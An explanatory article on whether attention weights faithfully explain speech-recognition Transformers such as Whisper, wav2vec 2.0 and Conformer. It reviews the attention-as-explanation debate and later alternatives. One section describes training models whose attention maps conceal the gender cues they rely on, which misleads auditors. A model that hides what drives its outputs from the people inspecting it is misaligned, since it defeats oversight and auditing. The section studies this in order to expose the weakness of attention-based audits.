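# Attention weights as explanations of speech models: redundant heads and the role of value vectors

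## What are attention weights, heads and value vectors in a speech model?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. Most current systems build on the Transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, and each layer updates every vector with a mixture drawn from the whole sequence. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Each weight belongs to a pair of positions, so people often plot the weights as a heat map and read it as an explanation of which stretch of sound led the system to write each word. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights in text models can be read this way, but far fewer have tested it in speech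 models.

### From sound to text

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for example, takes audio in 30-second segments, sampled 16,000 times a second (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. Later versions use 128 bands, according to *DiCoW* (2025). The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running up. Each column is a frame, a vector that represents a short slice of audio. Thirty seconds of audio give 3,000 frames. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the time axis, then halve the sequence to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. These vectors are also called frames.

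The 1,500 vectors pass through the encoder, a stack of 4 layers in the smallest Whisper and 32 in the original large one. Each layer first mixes information between positions by attention, then transforms each position separately with a small feed-forward network. The encoder also outputs 1,500 vectors, but each now contains information from other positions, a process called context mixing. A second stack, the decoder, generates the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced.

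The usual score for the transcript is the word error rate (WER). It counts the words that the system substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divides by the number of words $N$ in a human reference transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Transcribing "the cat sat on the mat" as "the cat sat on mat" is one deletion in six words, a word error rate (WER) of about 17%. Insertions can push the rate past 100%. WER also counts harmless differences of format as errors. When Radford and colleagues standardised the text, WER fell by up to half on several datasets, usually because of quirks such as a reference transcript that splits contractions with a space.

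### One head, step by step

An attention head is one self-contained run of the attention computation, and a layer has several heads working in parallel. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the vectors that enter the layer, one per frame. The head has three matrices of its own, learned in training, and uses them to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

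Queries and keys serve only to settle the proportions. The value vectors are the material that the head mixes. To update frame $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every frame, divides by the square root of the key's length $d$, and applies the softmax function, which makes every score positive and makes the set add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{T} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

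Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that frame $i$ gives to frame $j$. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there because dot products of long vectors grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training stalls. (Engineers also use "weights" for the learned matrices. Those stay fixed after training, whereas the attention weights come out differently for every utterance.) The head's output at frame $i$, its context vector, is the weighted sum of the values:

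$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe the context vector as a convex combination of value vectors, which is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to one.

Here is a numerical example with three frames. Suppose the head is updating frame 2, whose query is $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. Keys have four components, so the divisor is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The value vectors have only two components, to keep the sums short.

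| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Dot product with the query | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Weight times value | (0.665, 0) | (0, 0.489) | (0.180, 0.090) |

The bottom row adds up to the context vector $(0.845, 0.579)$. Frame 1 has two thirds of the weight but adds nothing to the second component, because a position's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

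Now suppose that a second head in the same layer, with its own three matrices, produces the context vector $(0.1, 0.4)$ for frame 2. The layer writes the two end to end as $(0.845, 0.579, 0.1, 0.4)$ and multiplies by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which brings the result back to the size of $x_2$. The same step can be written as a sum over the $H$ heads. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, use this form for speech models (constant offsets omitted here):

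$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

$W_O^h$ is the block of the output projection that belongs to head $h$. The old vector $x_i$ is also in the sum because the layer adds its result to its input. So even a frame whose attention weight on itself is zero keeps its own content.

Vaswani and colleagues used several heads so that a layer could draw on different positions for different kinds of information, which a single head tends to blur by averaging. If several heads give their weight to the same frames, some of them may be redundant.

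The encoder of the original large Whisper model has 32 layers with 20 heads each. Every head computes 1,500 × 1,500 weights for 30 seconds of audio, which comes to 1.44 billion weights in the encoder alone. Anyone who plots "the attention" therefore has to choose which weights to show or how to average them.

### Three designs, and where attention sits in each

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Cross-attention uses the same formula, but the queries come from the decoder's text positions and the keys and values come from the encoder's audio positions. Speech models differ in which of the two they contain.

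wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, built at Facebook, has only an encoder. It skips the spectrogram. Seven convolutional blocks read the raw waveform and emit a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound, and 12 or 24 Transformer layers follow. The developers first trained it without transcripts, by masking about half of the time steps and having the model pick the right content for each gap out of 101 candidates. They then added a single output layer and fine-tuned on transcribed speech with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). In CTC the model assigns every frame a character or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeats and drops blanks, so that "hh-e-ll-lo-" becomes "hello". The only attention here is self-attention among frames. No row of weights belongs to an output word, because the characters come straight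 off the frames.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model with attention in three places. The encoder has self-attention among frames. Each decoder layer has self-attention among the text tokens written so far, with later tokens masked out, followed by cross-attention to the audio. For every token the decoder writes, each cross-attention head produces a row of 1,500 weights over the recording, and this row most resembles an explanation of a word.

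*Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020) changes the encoder layer to run a feed-forward module, then self-attention, then a convolution module, then a second feed-forward module. Its developers at Google reasoned that self-attention handles long-range relations well but is weaker on fine local patterns, which convolution picks up efficiently. Their experiments supported this. When they turned the Conformer back into a plain Transformer step by step, removing the convolution raised WER from 4.5% to 4.9% on the harder test portion of LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of read audiobooks. In a Conformer, neighbouring frames therefore also exchange information through the convolution, which the attention weights don't capture.

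Conformer is an encoder that developers combine with different decoders. Gulati and colleagues used a small recurrent network as the decoder, so their model has no cross-attention. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transformer decoder, which includes cross-attention.

All three designs are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of speech recognisers, lists 28 open models with Conformer-based encoders, 25 with Whisper-based ones and 15 with self-supervised encoders of the wav2vec kind, as of 27 March 2026 (hybrids count twice). A model with a Conformer-type encoder and a Transformer decoder had the lowest average WER on short English recordings, 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3.

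Twelve entries in that count decode with a large language model. In the usual design, described in *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026), a speech encoder processes the audio, a projection layer maps the encoder's output into the language model's vector space, and the language model receives these audio vectors followed by a written instruction. Text and audio then form one sequence, and the language model's self-attention takes the place of the cross-attention used in Whisper. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, treat the two as counterparts and derive word timings from either. According to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a minority of audio language models keep a separate cross-attention instead.

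| Design | Self-attention | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only (wav2vec 2.0 with CTC) | Among audio frames | None |
| Encoder-decoder (Whisper) | Among audio frames; among text tokens | From text tokens to audio frames |
| Conformer encoder | Among audio frames, alongside convolution | Only if the decoder is a Transformer |
| Speech-augmented language model | Among audio frames in the encoder; among audio and text positions together in the language model | Usually none |

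### Frames are not words

A text model's positions are words or word pieces, so a reader can judge what a weight on one of them means. A weight in a speech model is harder to interpret because each position usually covers only part of a word. According to Papi and colleagues, a speech input is about ten times as long as the matching text, so developers commonly shorten it with convolutions before the encoder layers. In the French recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues studied, a word lasted 369 milliseconds on average and took up 19 encoder frames. If a head spreads half of its weight evenly over such a word, each frame gets less than 3%. To draw conclusions about words, Mohebbi and colleagues had to find the word boundaries with a separate alignment program and then average over the frames inside each word.

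Speech sequences stay long inside a language model. Park, Li and Qiu (2026) report in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* that a minute of speech becomes 750 to 1,500 positions. They found that at the second layer of the language model Qwen3-Omni-30B, text positions gave 16.2% of their attention to audio, against 3.6% to images in a comparable test.

Neighbouring frames are also nearly alike. Whisper's 25-millisecond windows start every 10 milliseconds, so adjacent windows share 15 milliseconds of sound, and a held vowel changes little over several more frames. Similar frames tend to have similar keys, and similar keys receive similar weights. The information at a highly weighted frame is therefore probably in the neighbouring frames too, which makes it hard to say that this frame in particular mattered.

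Some positions hold no speech. Whisper pads short recordings with silence up to 30 seconds, and Mohebbi and colleagues point out that its encoder has no mask to exclude the padding. A five-second utterance fills 250 of the 1,500 positions, but the other 1,250 still take part in every softmax.

### Why people read weights as explanations

In this literature, an explanation is an account of what in the input or the computation produced a given output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge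 sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction.

Attention weights score well on plausibility for three reasons. The model computes them anyway, so they need almost no extra computation, whereas methods that repeatedly alter the input and measure how the output changes need a lot on large models. They add up to one, so people tend to read them as shares of responsibility. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) uses this property, adding up the weights that a prompt's last token gives to audio positions to get the fraction of attention that goes to sound. Attention weights also make good pictures. Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples. In speech, text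 and audio run in the same order, so a cross-attention map from a suitable head can show a striking diagonal band, word after word.

*Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) found heads whose attention maps give word timings close to those of a dedicated alignment program, though nobody had trained Whisper for that. Researchers have also read attention weights this way in language models. *When Sounds Turn Heads* (2026) treats head weights as showing which part of the audio each token attends to, and also intervenes on the heads to test their contribution.

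The intervention matters because an attention map can match the true timing of words without faithfully explaining the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by human-provided labels, since these reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. A faithful explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. If Whisper writes a word that nobody said, the map has no correct stretch of audio to match, but the explanation still has to account for what produced the word.

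Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and given inputs. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

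## Why is it disputed that attention weights explain a prediction?

The dispute began in 2019 over models that read text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on twelve tasks and found that very different attention weights often led to the same prediction. They warned against presenting highly weighted words as responsible for an output. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiments allowed too much freedom in choosing alternative weights to support this conclusion, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation.

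Nearly all the models in this dispute were simpler than a Transformer. A recurrent network called a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) reads the words one at a time, once forwards and once backwards, and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention head takes a weighted average of the hidden states to form one context vector, and a classifier turns that vector into a label such as "positive review". Each text therefore has a single row of attention weights, one per word, and the hidden states serve as the value vectors.

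### Comparing the weights with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words were responsible for an output, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They computed two such measures for every word. The gradient score estimates how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each score and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's $\tau$. This statistic is the share of word pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently. A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

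The texts included film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries. For the BiLSTM, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and the class. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the average correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the mismatch. A BiLSTM's hidden state can contain information from every word in the text, but a heat map shows that state's attention weight on a single word.

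Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. Kendall's $\tau$ also counts the order of words that hardly matter, which could artificially lower the measured agreement with attention. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on average these two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing and focused their reply on the experiments with alternative weights.

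### Replacing the weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights at random 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|\hat y_{1c} - \hat y_{2c}\right|$$

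With two classes, the change in output is the change in the probability of one of them. In many texts, shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output, even where a single word had held most of the weight. The main exception was detecting diabetes in discharge summaries. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output a lot, probably because a few telltale words decide such cases.

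Jain and Wallace then looked for alternative weights deliberately. For each text, they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original $\alpha$ that kept the prediction within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ (0.01 for classification):

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

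The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two put weight on entirely different words. The search often came close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste". The search found weights that were highest on "was" instead, and the model gave the same strongly negative score of 0.01.

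Wiegreffe and Pinter had two objections to Jain and Wallace's experiment. First, the model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace cut this link and inserted weights that the model might never produce. Second, Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match one output value, and it's not surprising that it succeeded.

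A fairer opponent, in their view, is a complete second model that has to work for every text with a single set of parameters. They trained such an adversary to copy the predictions of the base model $b$ while moving its own attention weights away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the adversary's weights $\alpha_a$ move away from the base model's weights $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. On four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose weights differed from the original model's by more than 0.4 in JSD on average, while the predictions shifted by only 0.014 to 0.036 and accuracy held. They accept this as evidence that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though they think the text-by-text search considerably exaggerates the effect.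 The effect may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, applied the same training method to question answering and to inference between sentences, but the method didn't produce different weights there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether learned attention weights improved the model's performance. They retrained the BiLSTM with the weights frozen so that every word in a text got equal weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, fell by less than 0.01. They excluded both datasets from the rest of the study, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these datasets, 20 Newsgroups, so those correlations are probably weak evidence about models that depend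 on attention.

Attention weights also vary somewhat between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed much the same on short film reviews (the SST dataset) but varied a good deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. For that class, it is therefore less remarkable that an adversarially trained model can have weights far from the original model's.

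For their last test, they trained a separate small network that sees each word in isolation. They fixed its attention weights in advance to those of the BiLSTM, to those of an adversary, or to equal values. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word network, adversary's weights |
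|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, and beat the weights that this network learned for itself. The adversary's weights worked poorly on every dataset except anaemia. The BiLSTM's learned weights therefore pick out words that matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM based its own decision on those words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversary on diabetes, because the version that supplied the weights had dropped to an F1 of 0.690.

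### Must an explanation be unique?

Jain and Wallace assume that a faithful explanation shouldn't have very different alternatives that fit the same prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this requirement exclusivity. In the film review, Jain and Wallace argue, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that people use attention as one possible explanation among others, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

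Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't need to be exclusive, and should be tested by asking people whether the highlighted words make sense to them. If it has to show how the inputs led to the output, they accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement. Jain and Wallace allow that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations, though they would want the model to highlight all of them.

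Finding other attention weights that give the same output undermines a claim people often read into a heat map, that the output would have been different if the attention had gone elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the actual weights played no part. A text can contain several words that would each be enough for the same label, so the model may have used the highlighted word even though attention to another word would have produced the same label.

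For speech, the exclusivity requirement has to specify a time scale. Neighbouring frames are so alike that moving weight between them would probably leave the transcript unchanged, so a frame-by-frame test would reject an attention map even if its weight was on the right sound.

### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They ignored what happens before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter it. In a trained classifier, they set the weights of chosen positions to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

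Serrano and Smith used four datasets, which consisted of product, restaurant and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten classes each. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had a first layer over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences, and in those models they tested only the second layer.

Erasing the position with the highest weight usually changed the class probabilities more than erasing a random one, which supports using the weights as explanations. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, for 84% to 90% of the texts, neither erasure changed the predicted class, even though these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

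Serrano and Smith therefore erased positions in order of weight, starting with the highest, and counted how many erasures it took to change the decision. They repeated this with a random order and with orders based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and on the product of weight and gradient. If another order changes the decision after fewer erasures, the weights aren't the best available ranking. Ordering by weight often took fewer erasures than the random order. Ordering by gradient took fewer than ordering by weight for more than half of the texts in ten of the 16 models with an encoder. In all 16, the gradient order took fewer erasures than the weight order at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

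The type of encoder also mattered. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder was a convolution that mixes only adjacent words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the weights ranked positions about as well as the gradients did. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for encoders that process each word separately. In both studies, attention weights became more informative as the vectors they weighted contained less information about the surrounding words.

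Counting erasures can mislead when a text repeats its evidence. If two sentences both reveal that a question is about sport, erasing either one alone changes nothing, although the model may have used both. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for parts of a network, where removing one of two redundant components suggests that it is unimportant and only removing both reveals their role. Serrano and Smith add that a change of class is too coarse a signal for tasks with very many possible outputs, such as translation, where almost any disturbance might change the result. The same would apply to a speech recogniser that chooses each token from a large vocabulary.

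### Training a model to hide what it uses

The alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's experiments never came from a working model, so no one would have relied on them as an explanation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made this criticism and trained models whose actual weights mislead. They chose a set $I$ of words that the model needs for its task, called them impermissible, and added a penalty to the training objective:

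$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

The sum is the total attention on impermissible words. The penalty is zero when this total is zero and grows without limit as it approaches one.

In one task, a BiLSTM read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made words such as "Ms." useful clues. Accuracy was 96.4% with these words and 93.3% without them. After training with the penalty on attention to gender words, the share of attention on them fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The method also worked on BERT, a Transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. The average share across the manipulated heads fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

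Despite the penalty, the models still used information from the impermissible words, but in different ways. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on gender pronouns to zero, and the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly, because the hidden states of neighbouring words already contained information from the pronouns. The accuracy of a model without a recurrent encoder fell to about 50%, so it had been using the tiny weights. Its vectors for the impermissible words had grown much longer during training, and a long vector can contribute a lot to the context vector even when its weight is small.

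Three graduate students then looked at 50 biographies for each of several attention maps. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary map and none when they saw the manipulated one. They still rated the manipulated map 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the ordinary map's 3.00. Three people are a very small sample, but the result shows how a developer could mislead an auditor who inspects only attention weights.

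These experiments don't show that attention weights hide what a model relies on when the model hasn't been trained to hide it. The training also reduced performance in some tasks. When a BiLSTM judged film reviews followed by an irrelevant sentence, the milder penalty lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. In English-to-German translation with recurrent networks, the stronger penalty cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

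### Saliency methods as an alternative

By 2020 several groups were trying to make attention weights more faithful. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned whether this was necessary. Most earlier papers were meant to show a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed for that purpose. A saliency map takes into account the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in it, where the vectors may already contain information from other words.

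Bastings and Filippova describe three families of methods. Occlusion removes a word and measures how the output changes, at the cost of one extra run of the model per word. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share. The simplest gradient methods need only one run forwards and one backwards. A common one multiplies the gradient by the input:

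$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \cdot x_i$$

Here $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$. Multiplying the gradient by the input separates the effect an input has from the effect it could have. For example, if a model computes $5x_1 + x_2$ on the input $(0, 2)$, the gradients are 5 and 1, but the first number is zero and adds nothing to the output. The products are 0 and 2, which are the actual contributions.

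Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 result by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods match words with their translations better than attention does, even though translation is where researchers first plotted attention to inspect a model. Their case for saliency methods is strong when the goal is to rank the inputs. They also list known faults of these methods, some of which give unintuitive results or break basic rules that saliency scores should obey. Removing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. They leave room for studying what attention does inside a model, which is a different goal.

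### Transformers and later defences

More evidence is needed before applying these results to speech Transformers. Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, and Jain and Wallace limit their strongest claims to recurrent encoders. A Transformer has many heads in many layers, and its vectors also reach the next layer by a path that skips attention. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested and the earlier studies as largely about classification.

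Every Transformer layer mixes information across positions again, so the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent encoders could be worse in Transformers. But a model that turns one sequence into another usually needs attention, while a classifier may barely need it. When Pruthi and colleagues gave all source words equal weight in their translation model, BLEU fell from 24.4 to 18.5. Cross-attention in a speech recogniser has a similar job, so the finding that equal weights do little harm in news classification is probably a poor guide to it.

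Training can also make a model more dependent on its attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a training objective in which the model has to recover masked words from their hidden states, which ties each state more closely to its own word. On 20 Newsgroups, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered this model's score by 76.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary model. On AG News, another news dataset, the added objective made no such difference.

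Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention weights by removing the part that has no effect. When a text is long enough, different weights can produce the same context vector. Naim and Asher split each row of weights into a component that determines the context vector and a component that cancels out, and keep only the first, which they call "efficient attention". Weights that produce the same context vector then have the same efficient attention, which answers the objection that the explanation isn't unique.

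They tested this on four of the datasets from the original dispute, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture instead of a full Transformer. Substituting efficient attention for the original weights left the predictions nearly unchanged. To show that different efficient attention gives different predictions, they subtracted every weight from 1, which changed the predictions by 0.06 to 0.18 on average. This intervention is hard to interpret because subtracting each of the $n$ weights from 1 gives numbers that add up to $n - 1$. Unless one rescales them, the context vector becomes far larger than in training, which could change the predictions by itself.

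The theory also has two gaps. It guarantees that the efficient weights are unique for a given context vector, but Jain and Wallace's argument was about equal predictions, and a classifier can give many different context vectors the same label. Naim and Asher also claim that efficient attention weights are never negative, which a small example contradicts. If three positions have the scalar values 1, 0 and −1 and the attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These add up to one and give the same context vector, 0.97, but a negative weight can't be a share of attention.

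Most recent work combines the weights with other information. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each weight by its gradient after setting negative gradients to zero. This resembles the product ranking that worked well for Serrano and Smith. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), relevance propagation and attention rollout have become standard methods for Transformers. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the path that skips attention, and multiplies the results across layers. It follows information through the whole network, but still treats the weights as the true proportions in which attention mixes its inputs.

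*Contribution Weights* (2026) tested that assumption on Transformers by deleting tokens in order of importance. Raw attention weights performed worst of the measures compared. Multiplying them by the length of the value vectors improved the ranking, and accounting for the vectors' direction improved it further. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also concludes that raw attention maps are unreliable as causal explanations. Kadem and Zheng still consider the maps a useful source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the model.

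In the table below, a failure is a result that counts against reading the weights as an explanation.

| Test | What it manipulates | What a failure shows | What a failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Nothing in the attention layer; it compares rankings of words | Attention and other scores rank the words differently | Which ranking is right |
| Permutation | Shuffles the weights and keeps the hidden states | The prediction hardly depends on where the weight lies | That the model ignored the highlighted words, since others may hold the same evidence |
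| Adversarial weights for one text | Searches for distant weights that keep the prediction | Very different weights would have given the same output | That a trained model would ever produce them |
| Adversarial weights for a whole model | Trains a second model to copy predictions with different weights | Two models can agree on the output and differ in their maps | That the first model's map is wrong about the first model |
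| Erasure | Sets weights to zero in order and rescales the rest | Another ranking finds a smaller set of decisive positions | That the erased positions were unused, since evidence may be repeated |
| Frozen equal weights | Trains the model with the same weight on every word | The task does not need learned attention | Anything about tasks that do need it |
| Weights as guides | Imposes the weights on a simpler network | The weights do not help a model that sees words in isolation | That the original model made no use of them |
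| Training for concealment | Penalises attention to chosen words | A low weight does not prove that a word had no influence | That ordinary training produces misleading maps |

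## Why can a large attention weight carry little information?

A position with a large attention weight adds little to a head's output if its value vector is short, and nothing if another vector cancels it. An attention map shows where a head moves information from, but not what information it moves. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the query and key matrices as capturing the source of the information, and the value and output matrices as capturing its content.

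### Short value vectors

Let $u_j^h = v_j^h W_O^h$ be the projected value vector of frame $j$ in head $h$. The part of the layer's output at frame $i$ that comes from attention is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, u_j^{h}$$

The inner sum is everything that frame $j$ contributes to frame $i$ through attention in this layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring that contribution by its length (the Euclidean norm):

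$$\Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, u_j^{h} \Big\|$$

For a single head, the norm-based measure of a frame's contribution is its attention weight times the length of its projected value vector. If one frame has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.2. A heat map of the weights would show the first frame with nine times the weight of the second, although its contribution is less than half as large.

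Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the length of the projected value vectors varies in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the head with the widest spread, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The largest corrections were for the separator, a token that marks the end of each paragraph in BERT's input. Earlier researchers had found that many heads give the separator very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's projected value vectors are short, and tend to be shortest where its weight is largest. Spearman's $\rho$ between weight and vector length, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary words.

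For ordinary words, then, attention weight and vector length are nearly unrelated, so they do not systematically cancel each other out. Lengths usually vary much less than weights do, so a weight is probably still a rough guide to the size of an ordinary word's contribution. The lengths still contain information that the weights lack, since rarer words had longer vectors ($\rho = 0.75$ between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length), whereas frequency and weight were almost unrelated ($\rho = 0.06$).

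Kobayashi and colleagues also applied the measure to a German-to-English translation Transformer. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest cross-attention weight or the largest norm-based contribution, then compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two dedicated alignment programs. Norms did better partly because the end-of-sentence marker often had a large weight but a short vector.

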